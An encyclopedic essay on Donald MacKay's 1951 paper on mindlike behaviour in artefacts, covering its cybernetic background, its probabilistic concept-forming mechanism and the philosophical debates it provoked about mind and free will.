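# Donald MacKay's "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts" (1951)

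## Goal-seeking machines and information theory before 1951

Donald MacKay (1922–1987) was a British physicist who worked on computing and information theory, and later on the brain. In "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1951, he asked how far an artificial mechanism could match the behaviour by which we judge that other people have minds. He described a mechanism that pursues goals, acts on probabilities and forms its own concepts, and then asked what the possibility of such a mechanism would imply about mind, free will and responsibility. He had worked out much of the engineering two years earlier, in a memorandum on combining digital and analogue computers.

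MacKay deliberately chose the word "artefact", which meant only something that somebody had built. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, a lecture he gave in November 1952, MacKay (1953) explained that "machine" had come to mean a servile mechanism that, more or less by definition, could form no purposes of its own. Asking whether a machine could have purposes therefore partly assumed the answer.

### From naval radar to the Ratio Club

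MacKay grew up in Wick, in the far north-east of Scotland, and was studying physics at St Andrews when the Admiralty recruited him to work on ship-based radar, according to Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*. Late in life, in a passage that Husbands and Holland quote in *The Ratio Club*, he recalled designing artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors during the war and studying how circuits could simulate outside events to guide ships, aircraft and missiles to a goal. He became a lecturer in physics at King's College London in 1946.

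These were analogue circuits. An analogue computer represents a quantity by a physical magnitude, typically a voltage, that varies smoothly with it, while a digital computer represents it by a string of digits. MacKay's own list of publications, on the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics' *Donald MacKay* page, includes a high-speed electronic function generator from 1947 and a method of multiplying and dividing by analogue circuits from 1949. His doctoral thesis was on solving the differential equations of physics electronically. When newspapers began to call the new digital computers "electronic brains", MacKay felt sure that the brain was not a digital computer, and he did not think it was an analogue computer in the usual sense either. Trying to say what it was put him on what he called a "slippery slope into brain research".

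In September 1949 the neurologist John Bates started the Ratio Club, a London dining club for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". The book was *Cybernetics* (1948), in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The club's twenty-one members met over beer in a basement of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases. Bates barred professors so that nobody would feel inhibited. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby was a member from the start, and Alan Turing joined soon after the first meeting. MacKay was the youngest member, and the club's name seems to come from his suggestion, the "MR Club", for *machina ratiocinatrix*, Latin for reasoning machine. In 1950 he spoke there on pattern recognition and on the concept of probability, both of which are very important in the 1951 paper.

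The opening speaker was the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whom MacKay had met over lunch that day. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, describe the lasting friendship that followed. It was an unlikely one, because MacKay was a strict Calvinist and McCulloch was a famous free spirit. MacKay spent 1951 in McCulloch's laboratory in Chicago.

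### Feedback as a model of purpose

MacKay liked to explain goal-seeking with a thermostat. As an electric heater warms a room, the mercury in a thermometer rises until, at a preset level, it opens a switch and the heater goes off. Once the room has cooled a little below the preset temperature, the mercury falls back, the switch closes and the heater comes on again. If someone raises the preset level, the heater starts at once and brings the room up to the new temperature.

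A thermostat registers only the difference between the current temperature and the preset one, and any difference triggers activity that tends to reduce it. It works without information about the weather or an open window. Engineers call the returning signals feedback, and MacKay called a system that works this way goal-seeking. If a target detector replaces the thermometer and steering gear replaces the heater, the same arrangement guides a missile that follows its target through evasive turns.

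Calling this "purpose" was a bolder step. Ashby had described the nervous system in similar terms in 1940, but the best-known statement came from Wiener's circle. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a system's present state and its goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) then proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, meaning that the system's present distance from its goal controls what it does next. On their account, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock, though useful to its owner, does not, because its movement does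 not tend towards a final state.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had several reasons for using feedback as their model of purposeful behaviour. When we lift a glass of water, we choose the result rather than the individual muscle movements, which is roughly how a servomechanism works. Scientists had also come to distrust talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future state the cause of a present one. Feedback avoided this problem, because the error that steers a torpedo is already present in its circuits. People and machines also fail in similar ways. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same with the glass of water, and spill it. Based on this resemblance, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in movement,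 a guess that physiologists could test.

Philosophers argued over the definition. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor called the essay "highly original and provocative" and thought it important enough to need an answer. The thermostat shows one weakness of the definition, since it pursues 20 degrees only because someone set the dial there. A sceptic can accept everything about feedback and still say that the machine only carries out somebody else's purpose, which is what "machine" had come to mean. MacKay replies to this objection in his memorandum.

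### What MacKay meant by information

McCulloch remarked in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that energy was irrelevant in these systems because it was information that went round the circuit. In 1949 there was more than one way to measure information.

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had published the measure that won. For a source that sends symbol *i* with probability pᵢ, it is

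H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The answer is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin yields one bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads yields none. Shannon was studying signal transmission and deliberately left out what the messages mean.

MacKay came to information theory from scientific measurement, where the pressing question is how much an observer has found out. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, places him in an "English School" of information theory and traces two of his ideas to the physicist Dennis Gabor and the statistician Ronald Fisher. Gabor had the idea of counting the independent features that a signal can carry, which MacKay called structural information. Fisher measured precision as the reciprocal of the variance, and this became MacKay's metrical information, the weight of evidence behind each feature.

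Suppose a physicist records a voltage for an hour. Averaging over each minute gives sixty readings, and so sixty independent features, each with a weight of 1. Averaging over every ten minutes gives only six, but if the errors are independent, each has a tenth of the variance and so a weight of 10. MacKay wrote of "bartering" one quantity for another in this way, and his own example was a galvanometer, which becomes more accurate as it responds more slowly.

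Unlike the other two measures, Shannon's depends only on how surprising the readings are. If the voltage each minute is equally likely to take any of eight values, independently of the minute before, each of the sixty readings carries 3 bits, for a total of 180. If the physicist could have predicted the entire trace, the readings carry no bits, although the record still has sixty features and is just as precise. MacKay kept Shannon's quantity alongside the other two, but renamed it "selective information" because it concerns selection from a set of possibilities. In his introductory talk to the Ratio Club in October 1949, he argued that no single number could define information adequately.

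MacKay also hoped to include meaning in his theory, representing it by the direction of a vector in a space whose dimensions were the features. This idea was less well received. Anta reports that Gabor himself was uneasy about MacKay's philosophical claims, and that the American engineer Robert Fano ended his list of the subjects people called information theory with "miscellaneous speculations". Shannon's theory soon eclipsed MacKay's. The complaint of vagueness seems fair for the account of meaning but rather unfair for structural and metrical information, which rest on Gabor's and Fisher's definite measures. These two kinds of information also suit a machine that has to act on evidence, because it must register both what the evidence is about and how far to trust it.

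### The 1949 memorandum

MacKay dated "On the Combination of Digital and Analogue Computing Techniques in the Design of Analytical ..." 20 May 1949, almost four months before the Ratio Club first met and a year before Turing's paper on machine intelligence. MacKay's paper circulated as a mimeograph and was printed only in the proceedings of a 1958 symposium. Its subject is an autonomous artefact that would do more than carry out the calculations its operators set.

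MacKay described the digital half of such a device in the 1952 lecture. The designer gives every fact a code number made of ones and zeros, with each digit answering one of a set of standard yes-or-no questions, as in the game of twenty questions. The device can then draw conclusions from the facts by doing arithmetic on their code numbers. It could in principle reason as elaborately as anyone liked, and it could hold a conversation on a suitable topic such as chess.

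The artefact would still be deterministic by MacKay's test, which is to build two identical artefacts and give them identical information. If they always do the same thing, the design is deterministic, however flexible either one looks by itself. MacKay says only that people commonly suppose human beings would not always match in this way. On that supposition, a deterministic artefact lacks something we expect of a person.

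The memorandum's remedy was to add noise, meaning random fluctuation, in controlled amounts. Take an element that responds only when the signal reaching it exceeds a threshold S₀. Without noise, a signal S just below S₀ never produces a response and one just above always does. Add noise of typical size N and the outcome becomes a matter of chance, with odds that depend on S. To put numbers on this, assume that the noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation N. The assumption and the figures that follow are illustrations and not MacKay's. The chance of a response is then

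P = Φ((S − S₀)/N)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Let S₀ = 1 and N = 0.5. A signal of 0.5 falls one standard deviation short of the threshold and gets a response about 16% of the time. A signal of 1 gets one 50% of the time, and a signal of 1.5 about 84%.

According to MacKay, the artefact's style of behaviour depends on two ratios, S/S₀ and N/S₀. The Gaussian formula depends only on these ratios, so a small table covers the main cases.

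| Signal (S/S₀) | Little noise (N/S₀ = 0.1) | Moderate noise (N/S₀ = 0.5) | Heavy noise (N/S₀ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0% | 2% | 31% |
| 0.5 | about 0% | 16% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | about 100% | 84% | 60% |

With little noise, the element behaves much like an ordinary logical switch. Weak signals never trigger it, strong ones always do, and the outcome is uncertain only for signals very near the threshold. With heavy noise, it responds nearly a third of the time without any signal, and a strong signal less than doubles that rate. An artefact made of such elements would be erratic. The middle column is the interesting one because the signal there changes how likely the element is to respond without determining whether it does.

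Noise changes the result of the two-artefact test. If two identical elements each receive a signal of 0.5 and independent noise at the moderate level, they will agree about 73% of the time. The chance that they agree on ten such decisions in a row is roughly 4%, so two artefacts with the same design and the same inputs would soon behave differently.

Husbands and Holland recount that Walter Pitts, McCulloch's collaborator, later objected to random settings in Ashby's work because one sequence of numbers is as good as another, wherever it comes from. The objection would also apply to MacKay if noise only made an artefact unpredictable, but noise at a threshold also lets digital parts carry an analogue quantity. A yes-or-no element without noise discards the strength of its signal. At the moderate noise level, a hundred such elements will give about 16, 50 or 84 responses as the signal goes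 from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5. Weak evidence then has a small influence where it would otherwise have had none. The mechanism of the 1951 paper relies heavily on graded chances of this kind.

Adding noise to a machine makes its behaviour unpredictable, but someone else still sets its goal, as a person sets a thermostat's dial. MacKay claimed that the designer need not set the artefact's particular goals. The designer might fix only an overriding principle, such as seeking stability, and leave the artefact to develop subsidiary purposes from its own history.

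Ashby's Homeostat, finished in 1948, shows the beginnings of this. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Whenever a magnet swung too far from the centre, switches kept changing the machine's internal settings, more or less at random, until all four magnets stayed within bounds. Ashby had fixed what counted as stable and how the machine searched for stability, but its final settings depended on what had disturbed it and which trials happened to succeed.

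MacKay's artefact would go much further, because it would develop purposes and could take part in conversation. Whatever people said to it would become part of the history from which its purposes grew. MacKay accepted that anyone who talked with the artefact could influence it, and to that extent its designer would no longer be the only person shaping what it pursued.

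## The mechanism proposed in the 1951 paper

MacKay read *Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts* on 13 November 1950 to the Philosophy of Science Group, then a branch of the British Society for the History of Science. The printed version appeared in August 1951 on pages 105 to 121 of the journal's second volume.

In *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, his abstract of the talk, MacKay wanted to know how far an artefact could go in principle, and what that would mean for philosophy. He began by excluding analogies between brains and the computers of the day, as well as much that people were calling cybernetics.

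MacKay started from what people do and asked what sort of mechanism could do the same, while people who talked of "electronic brains" started from an existing calculator and marvelled at it. Norman thinks that MacKay's choice of words helped. People can observe and compare "mindlike behaviour", whereas "Mentality in Machines", the title of a 1952 Aristotelian Society symposium on much the same subject, invites an argument about what mentality really is. Norman connects this caution with a motto of MacKay's: "When short of data, keep mind open, and mouth shut."

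The paper's main claim was that MacKay's mechanism might in principle parallel "all describable forms of human behaviour". This was a bold claim, but the word "describable" limits it a good deal, because a designer can only aim at behaviour that somebody has specified.

### From a cistern to a reasoning mechanism

According to Norman, MacKay held that goal-directed activity needs only two parts, an evaluator that measures the current state and an effector that changes it. These are the thermometer and the heater's switch in a thermostat, and the float and the valve in a lavatory cistern. Neither part is goal-directed by itself. If someone disconnects the float, the valve either stays shut or lets the cistern overflow.

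MacKay called an item that the artefact receives through its senses a receptum (plural recepta). In his reasoning mechanism, a receptum makes some responses more likely and others less likely but does not determine what the artefact does next, whereas each water level in a cistern produces exactly one valve setting. MacKay defined the meaning of a receptum, for this mechanism, as a "probability-spectrum" over the responses that the mechanism could make.

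A driver who sees an amber light may brake, hold the same speed or accelerate. The probability of each response depends on the driver and the road. Under MacKay's definition, those probabilities are the meaning of the light for that driver. A siren and a flashing lamp mean the same thing to an artefact if its probability of making each response is the same for both signals, however much they differ physically. The same siren may mean different things to two artefacts with different histories. This definition is easier to work with than MacKay's vector account of meaning.

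MacKay defined meaning in terms of response but allowed the response to be internal, so his definition covers the many cases in which people understand something and do nothing about it. The artefact holds a formal representation of "that which is the case", and a receptum may change that representation without causing any movement. For example, someone who hears that a bridge has closed may sit still at the time but take a different road to work the next morning.

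In the 1952 lecture, MacKay pointed out that a self-guided missile already contains an internal representation of this sort, since electrical quantities inside it represent the distances and speeds used in its calculations. He thought designers could readily extend the principle to abstract ideas. The 1951 mechanism needed this extension because a missile's designer decides in advance which voltage stands for which distance, and nobody can draw up such a list for everything an artefact might encounter.

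### Recognition by replication

MacKay proposed that an artefact recognises an item when it responds with an activity of its own that replicates the item's form. The replica is "formal", so the artefact need not draw or build anything. It goes through internal steps whose pattern matches that of the input. A camera receives a triangle when light from the triangle changes its film, but it does not recognise the triangle because it makes no such response.

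MacKay argued that going through these steps amounts to naming the item. The artefact can later repeat the steps when the item is no longer there, and so use them to stand for it. An artefact that recognises by replication gets its symbols from its own success at matching, whereas the designer of the digital device in the 1952 lecture names items by assigning them code numbers.

MacKay described abstraction as the problem of naming an invariant, a feature that stays the same while the signals carrying it change. Triangles, for example, come in many sizes and positions, and no two produce quite the same signals. A machine that recognised triangles by matching them against a stored template would need either a huge stock of templates or some way of resizing and turning the one it has, because a template fits only one size and one angle.

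MacKay's solution was to look for the invariant in the response. He wrote of an "equilibrant" response, borrowing the physicists' word for a force that balances all the other forces on a body. An equilibrant response balances the incoming signals so that the evaluator registers no mismatch. If one mode of response balances every transformed version of an item, the artefact can use that mode as the item's name.

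The mechanism could work as in the following example, whose details are illustrative and not MacKay's. Suppose that an artefact has a pointer and two elementary acts. It can move the pointer straight ahead until the line bends, and it can turn the pointer until it faces along the line again. The evaluator registers any gap between the pointer and the line. The artefact gets round a triangle and back to its starting point by repeating the two acts three times, and it gets round a square by repeating them four times. Feedback stops each run at the corner, so the routine does not need to specify the lengths of the sides. The same routine works on a triangle two centimetres or two metres across, upright or tilted. Once the artefact can run through the triangle routine internally, without moving the pointer, that routine can serve as its symbol for "triangle".

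The artefact also has to decide which routine to use before it has gone all the way round. Suppose that it has three to choose from, for equal-sided triangles, squares and circles, and that it has met more squares than anything else. It begins with probabilities of 30% for the triangle routine, 50% for the square and 20% for the circle. As each new piece of evidence arrives, it revises them by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities:

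new p(r) = p(r) L(r) / Σ p(s) L(s)

Here p(r) is the current probability of routine r, and L(r) is how likely the new evidence would be if r were the right routine. The sum runs over all three routines and keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%. Suppose a long straight stretch has a likelihood of 0.9 for triangles and squares and 0.1 for circles. A corner that turns the pointer about 120 degrees, as in an equal-sided triangle, has a likelihood of 0.8 for triangles and 0.1 for the other two, to allow for misreadings.

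| Evidence so far | Triangle routine | Square routine | Circle routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| A straight stretch | 36% | 61% | 3% |
| One 120-degree corner | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| A second such corner | 97% | 3% | under 1% |

Each row of the table is a probability-spectrum in MacKay's sense. The straight stretch practically rules out a circle, but a square is still more probable than a triangle. The first corner makes the triangle more probable. If the corner were blurred, so that it was only slightly more likely on a triangle than on a square, the probabilities would hardly move. The weight of evidence, MacKay's metrical information, would enter the mechanism here.

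### New concepts and hypotheses

The artefact described so far starts with its three routines. MacKay also claimed that it could discover and name new invariants for itself, by a "self-guiding statistical discovery-process". The artefact tries out combinations of its elementary acts, and the result of each trial changes the probabilities of what it tries next. A combination that keeps working becomes more and more probable until the artefact produces it as a unit.

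The process has to be "self-guiding" because blind trial would take far too long. If an artefact has ten elementary acts and a figure needs six of them in the right order, there are a million possible sequences. An artefact that tries whole sequences at random and learns only whether each one succeeded will need a million attempts on average. If the evaluator registers after every act whether the pointer is still on the line, the artefact can settle each step before going on to the next. It then needs about ten tries per step, or sixty in all. The process is therefore practical only when the evaluator can detect partial success. It can do so when the task is following an outline, but not in many human problems, such as opening a safe, where a nearly correct combination gives the same result as a wild guess.

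MacKay next proposed that the artefact apply the same process to its own activity, which would allow it to generate hypotheses. He described hypotheses as abstractions from abstractive activity. In the example, the artefact's routines for triangles and squares share a pattern, since both consist of straight runs and turns repeated until the pointer returns to its starting point. An artefact that responded to this pattern would have a symbol for "polygon". It could also produce a routine with seven rounds before it had met any seven-sided figure. That routine would be a hypothesis in a reasonable sense of the word, because the artefact could then test whether the routine fitted anything.

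This may be the most attractive part of the design, because the artefact gets from signals to abstract ideas without needing a new kind of machinery at each level. The outline example is an easy case, though, because outlines have parts that come in an order, which suits replication well. It is much harder to say what steps an artefact would go through to replicate the colour red or the smell of smoke. It could have a distinctive response to smoke, but the response would not share a form with the smell, so MacKay's argument that the response names the item would be weaker there.

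### "In Search of Basic Symbols"

MacKay held that the artefact's elementary acts of response are its elementary concepts. The designer's choice of starting acts therefore limits what the artefact can later think about. An artefact that can only go straight and turn at corners will handle polygons well, but it can represent a circle only as a polygon with very many tiny sides, and it will never form the concept "red".

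In March 1951 MacKay gave a talk called "In Search of Basic Symbols" at the eighth Macy conference in New York. The Macy conferences were a series of small meetings on cybernetics, chaired by McCulloch, and MacKay took part despite his disclaimer about cybernetics. Much of the programme was about language and communication. The literary critic I. A. Richards spoke on the meaning of language, and Herbert Birch on communication between animals. MacKay spoke directly after Shannon, who presented a maze-solving machine. Shannon's machine had a far narrower task than MacKay's artefact, but unlike the artefact it had been built. The proceedings included, as an appendix, a paper on the vocabulary of information theory that MacKay had presented in London the year before.

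MacKay used the phrase "basic symbols" again in his 1952 lecture, where he explained why they were worth looking for. He thought it would be much simpler to organise an artefact's activity below the level of words than to make it choose directly among words. Its verbal output would then result from selections among a much smaller number of basic symbols. A small set can produce many combinations, since ten elementary acts give a million sequences of six, but this does not guarantee the right ones.

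The need for basic symbols also affects how much independence MacKay could claim for the artefact. He wanted it to form concepts that its designer had not put there. In the example it does form the concept "polygon" itself, but it builds that concept from acts the designer supplied. MacKay could fairly answer that people also form their concepts using eyes and hands they did not choose.

### Prejudice, emotion and originality

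MacKay claimed that analogues of several very human kinds of behaviour "suggest themselves automatically" once the mechanism works by probabilities. He mentioned emotional behaviour and the weighing of evidence, "prejudiced or otherwise".

Prejudice is the easiest to see. If the artefact in the example had a history in which almost everything was a square, it might begin with 96% for the square routine and 2% for each of the others. After the same straight stretch and first corner, it would still give the square routine 86%. After the second corner it would give the triangle 57% and the square 43%, whereas the first artefact was already at 97% for the triangle. Both artefacts would have used the same rule on the same evidence. If the second had started with a probability of zero for triangles, no number of corners would have changed it, because the rule multiplies by the starting figure.

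The mechanism also allows for prejudice in the sense of refusing to weigh evidence properly, which some would distinguish from the ordinary caution described so far. An artefact might treat every unwelcome signal as though it were blurred, and its probabilities would then hardly change whatever it met.

One way to fill in MacKay's suggestion about emotion is to let a single event shift many probabilities at once. After a loud bang, an artefact might become more likely to retreat in any of the ways it can, so that it backs away from a passing shadow it would normally only look at. As the shift wore off, the artefact would calm down. This resembles a frightened animal's behaviour rather well. Whether the artefact would feel frightened is a separate question, and MacKay was careful to write of analogues of emotional *behaviour*.

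Originality comes from randomness, the controlled noise of the 1949 memorandum. MacKay attributed the "interest and creativeness" of the artificial personality to it. An artefact that always made its most probable response would never test whether an improbable one worked better. With some randomness, it will occasionally try the square routine on a triangle. Usually this achieves nothing, but now and then an unlikely response fits something that none of the usual ones fitted, and feedback then makes that response more likely in future.

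### "Reasonable indeterminacy"

In a passage of the 1951 paper quoted by Norman, MacKay wrote that the interesting aspects of the artefact's behaviour come mainly from the combination of its goal-directed activity and its "reasonable indeterminacy". He did not think that goal-direction by itself raised any new philosophical issue, though he thought it helped to clear up confused ideas about mind. Goal-directed mechanisms were already familiar from the self-adjusting governors used on steam engines since James Watt's time and from toilet cisterns, which refill to a set level after each flush.

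By "reasonable" indeterminacy, MacKay meant choices that are statistically reasonable but individually unpredictable in principle. Indeterminacy alone is of little interest, since a pair of dice provides it. After one corner, the artefact in the table gives the triangle routine a probability of 82%. Over a hundred similar cases it will choose that routine about 82 times, which is a sensible response to the evidence. Nobody can predict its next choice, even with a full description of the artefact and of everything it has received. MacKay thought this combination gave the analogue of human free will a natural place in a physical mechanism, and much of the later argument about the paper concerned that claim.

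The indeterminacy makes the artefact less accurate on a fixed task with known odds. If the probabilities of 82%, 17% and 1% are accurate, an artefact that always picks the most probable routine will be right 82% of the time, while one that chooses in proportion to its probabilities will be right only about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.17² + 0.01²). Randomness is useful only when the artefact still has something to discover, which is the situation MacKay had in mind. A sensible designer would presumably want the randomness to decrease as the artefact gained experience.

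MacKay presented the artefact as a possibility in principle. His abstract reports no built machine or experiment. In it, he says that he was not proposing the artefact as a detailed model of the human brain, and that building an artificial man was "doubtless impracticable". In the 1952 lecture, he gave complexity as the reason, since the brain has some ten thousand million elements and the high-speed computers of the time had thousands of valves. He added that only questions of principle mattered philosophically. That is reasonable for an argument about what mechanisms could ever do, but the discovery process also has to find useful invariants in a tolerable amount of time, and only a working machine could have shown whether it would.

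## What MacKay concluded about minds, and the critics' replies

MacKay's philosophical conclusions rested mainly on an argument about tests. Defenders of human uniqueness often looked for something people do that no machine ever could, an approach MacKay later called the "argument from impotence". Norman explains that from 1951 onwards MacKay replied that anyone who describes the missing behaviour exactly has written the design specification for a machine that produces it. In the lecture of November 1952, MacKay stated the more general principle that to specify a behavioural test exactly is, in principle, to specify a mechanism that can meet it. If so, no behaviour that anyone can describe is beyond artefacts, and he thought it "misguided and foredoomed" to defend human dignity by searching for one.

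### From a test to a mechanism

The principle moves rather quickly from recognising a success to producing one. Anyone can check that 89 times 97 is 8,633, but finding the two factors from 8,633 alone takes a search. MacKay could answer that a machine can do the searching by testing each candidate in turn until one passes. If the test is exact and there are finitely many candidates, this will find an answer whenever there is one, although the search may take far too long to be practical.

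Some tasks can be specified exactly, yet no rule-following machine can do them. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. This refutes MacKay's principle if the principle covers every task that anyone can define, but it does not refute his claim about human behaviour, because nobody has shown that people can do the task either. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought people did have such an advantage over machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read in October 1959, he argued from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent machine that does arithmetic by rules must leave unproved some formula that we can see to be true. But we can see this only if we know that the machine is consistent, and we probably could not know that about a machine as complicated as a person.

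The mathematician H. Martyn Cundy objected more bluntly to MacKay's 1952 lecture to the Victoria Institute, a London society concerned with Christianity and science. According to Clarke, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten Genuine Faith?*, nobody had raised the subject there before. Cundy wrote that the principle was self-evident, because if we decide in advance what a machine is to do, we can imagine a machine that does it. We could record everything that happened to a real person, he argued, and play it back. "So what?" he asked. MacKay replied that behaviour includes dialogue, and that Cundy would be disappointed if he asked the artefact a question and heard a recorded answer to a different one.

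Cundy might have repaired his proposal by storing an answer to every possible question. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are 5,000¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, strings of ten words. Even if only one in a million million made sense, 10²⁵ would remain. A good answer also depends on what was said before. A table covering every sequence of three ten-word strings would need about 10¹¹¹ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

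MacKay used the figure of 5,000 words for an imaginary machine of his own, like a typewriter with one key for each word. Like the 1951 artefact, it would learn by trial and feedback, so that after "eaten my" it would favour words for food. Such a machine could respond to a question that nobody had anticipated, so MacKay was right that the problem was not trivial. But this also means that his case depends less on the argument from tests than he suggested, and more on the machine's ability to learn.

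### "Not proven"

MacKay argued that we cannot deduce that an artefact is conscious, even if it behaves in every way as if it were. He called the gap between such behaviour and consciousness "deductively unbridgeable". The same gap exists when we judge other people. He warned that anyone who framed a deductive test to exclude artefacts might find that, by the same test, nobody else could regard him as conscious.

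MacKay did not claim that anyone could specify a human personality completely. He thought it easy enough to specify an artefact that would be a tolerably intelligent and even emotional partner in conversation, but much less clear that people could ever understand themselves well enough to list everything it still lacked. He therefore gave the old Scots verdict of "Not proven" on whether an artefact could be fully human. He thought any barrier would lie in our knowledge of psychology, not in engineering, and he told another correspondent, R. J. C. Harris, that it might be permanent because analysing a personality disturbs it.

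These concessions make the position hard to attack. MacKay promises to supply any missing feature a critic can identify, and he has already allowed that there may be others the critic cannot identify.

The journal that published the 1951 paper printed two short notes on it. According to Norman, Pirenne's *Mind-Like Behaviour in Artefacts and the Concept of Mind* (1952) compared MacKay's paper with Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, the leading philosophical defence of behaviourism. MacKay evidently took an interest in Ryle, since his papers include ten pages of notes on him dated January 1952. The Manchester philosopher W. Mays followed with a note under the same title as Pirenne's (1952). MacKay replied to both in 1953.

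Mays made the case for private experience in *Can Machines Think?*, a separate essay directed at Turing. If a machine announced "I feel toothache", he wrote, we would not take the remark as we take it from a person, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. He also thought that how a result is reached matters more than the result itself. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised his judgement. The pin example is a better objection to a test of conversation alone than to MacKay's artefact, which would at least weigh evidence. The toothache example applies to both, but MacKay had already agreed that behaviour could not prove that anyone felt toothache.

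In July 1952 MacKay took part in the symposium "Mentality in Machines" with Wisdom and Spilsbury, at a joint session of two philosophical societies in Birmingham. The symposia were published as *Men and machines*. Norman contrasts MacKay's "empirical optimism" with the "sceptical metaphysics" of his colleagues, but MacKay ended his own paper cautiously. He wrote that we form our concept of mind from our experience, and that it would be more humble to leave open whether we could ever become aware of all the features of experience that go into it.

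Gordon Barnes raised a different doubt at the Victoria Institute. He pointed out that a child knows when its parent is angry long before it can argue by analogy. We seem to recognise other minds by intuition, and Barnes wondered whether we would have that intuition about something we knew was made of valves and wires. He also imagined a series running from MacKay's artefact down to a thermostat, and finally to a cork bobbing on water. He argued that either everything in the series had some sort of mind, or MacKay should say where minds began.

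MacKay agreed about intuition, but asked why knowing what something was made of should count as evidence. As for the series, we can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without being able to say at which hair a beard begins. The demand for a sharp line therefore fails, but the comparison helps less with any particular machine because, unlike with beards, nobody knows what minds consist of.

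### Algebra and ink

MacKay's account of mind began with the example of an algebra problem written on a sheet of paper. One person could describe the sheet completely as a distribution of ink, and another could describe it completely as algebra. Neither would have missed anything their vocabulary could express, and it would be silly to argue about which of them was right. Removing the ink would remove the algebra too, but no description of the ink would contain the idea of an unknown quantity. MacKay held that a physical description of someone's brain and a personal description of what that person is thinking are complementary in this way. He later used the term "nothing-buttery" for the mistake of concluding that there is nothing but ink.

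The 1951 paper already contained this idea, which MacKay took from physics, where light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as particles in others. He thought the question of how matter can produce mind came from mixing two points of view, the actor's and the spectator's. He said people who looked for the soul in a particular organ made the same mistake as those who took the brain apart and reported that the soul was not there. In a passage that Norman quotes, he compared them to a man looking for the "residence of triangularity" among the separate dots of a triangular pattern. His abstract likewise tied mindlike behaviour to the circulation of information, which an analysis of only the separate parts would miss.

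At the Victoria Institute, C. D. Curling asked how to tell complementary descriptions from contradictory ones. MacKay called this "the real problem". Without an answer, anyone caught in a contradiction could claim that the two statements were complementary. MacKay gave his fullest answer in 1968, using an example from geometry. If two points have the same pair of coordinates but are in different places, there is a contradiction if both lie in one plane, but not if one is above the other. Whether statements contradict each other therefore depends on how many dimensions the subject has, which can be known only from experience. The example makes the idea clear, but it is much harder to say what would count as evidence for an extra dimension in a person.

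Peter Alexander made a more detailed criticism in the journal *Mind* in 1956. As Norman reports it, Alexander argued that if two descriptions cover all the same features of a situation, one is a translation of the other and we need only one. If they cover different features, each deals with something the other cannot, and we should admit that science does not deal with everything. MacKay seemed to want both descriptions to be about the same data and yet both to be necessary.

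MacKay replied in 1957 that situations do not come already divided into features. A solid object casts one outline on the floor and another on the wall. Each projection includes every point of the object, and each leaves out something that the other shows. This answers Alexander's dilemma well by showing that two complete accounts of the same thing need not be translations of each other. But we can derive both outlines from a full three-dimensional description of the object, and nobody has a description of that kind from which to derive both a brain state and a thought.

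### Decisions and responsibility

In the paper's abstract, MacKay interpreted the "I" of the artefact as all the elements currently reacting, united into one organism by the information passing between them. On this view, the self is not a part that directs the rest, so it makes little sense to ask how it moves the machinery.

In his lecture, MacKay applied the same reasoning to human decisions. Brain events cause bodily movements, and decisions make people responsible, but he thought it was a mistake to treat a decision as another physical cause of the movement. A decision may correspond to a pattern of brain events spread over time, so it need not come before everything it is supposed to cause.

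On this account, we should judge responsibility by whether an act came from a decision, not whether it had a physical cause. A man can fairly disclaim a movement if his arm jerks against his will, but he cannot blame his brain for something he did deliberately, because a description of what his brain was doing is a description of him making the choice.

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, mentioned some brain operations on conscious patients. When surgeons stimulated one area, the patient's hand moved, and he said that he had not moved it. When they stimulated another, the patient said he was thirsty and accepted the thirst as his own. MacKay's question about the will gives the right answer for the hand. But if a surgeon could produce a decision as easily as a thirst, the patient would presumably say that he had willed the act, and by MacKay's standard he would be responsible for it.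 MacKay believed that using surgery to make an angry man peaceable would do violence to the man, but his question about the will does not cover such changes.

O. R. Barclay objected that the artefact had only the negative side of free will, freedom from logical constraint, and thought it misleading to equate this with human freedom. MacKay answered that no observable evidence can compel us to attribute free will to another human being either. That limit applies to artefacts and people alike, but it does not show that randomness amounts to freedom. By 1960 MacKay was also saying that noise in brain cells did not seem the right kind of indeterminacy for personal responsibility.

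MacKay now preferred an argument that would work even if the brain were completely deterministic. He imagined a super-scientist who knows the entire state of a man's brain and calculates what the man is about to decide. He asked whether the man would be right to believe the prediction if he saw it. Some predictions cause no trouble, such as one about the man's breathing rate. If reading it will make him breathe faster, the scientist can allow for the effect and write down the rate that will be correct afterwards.

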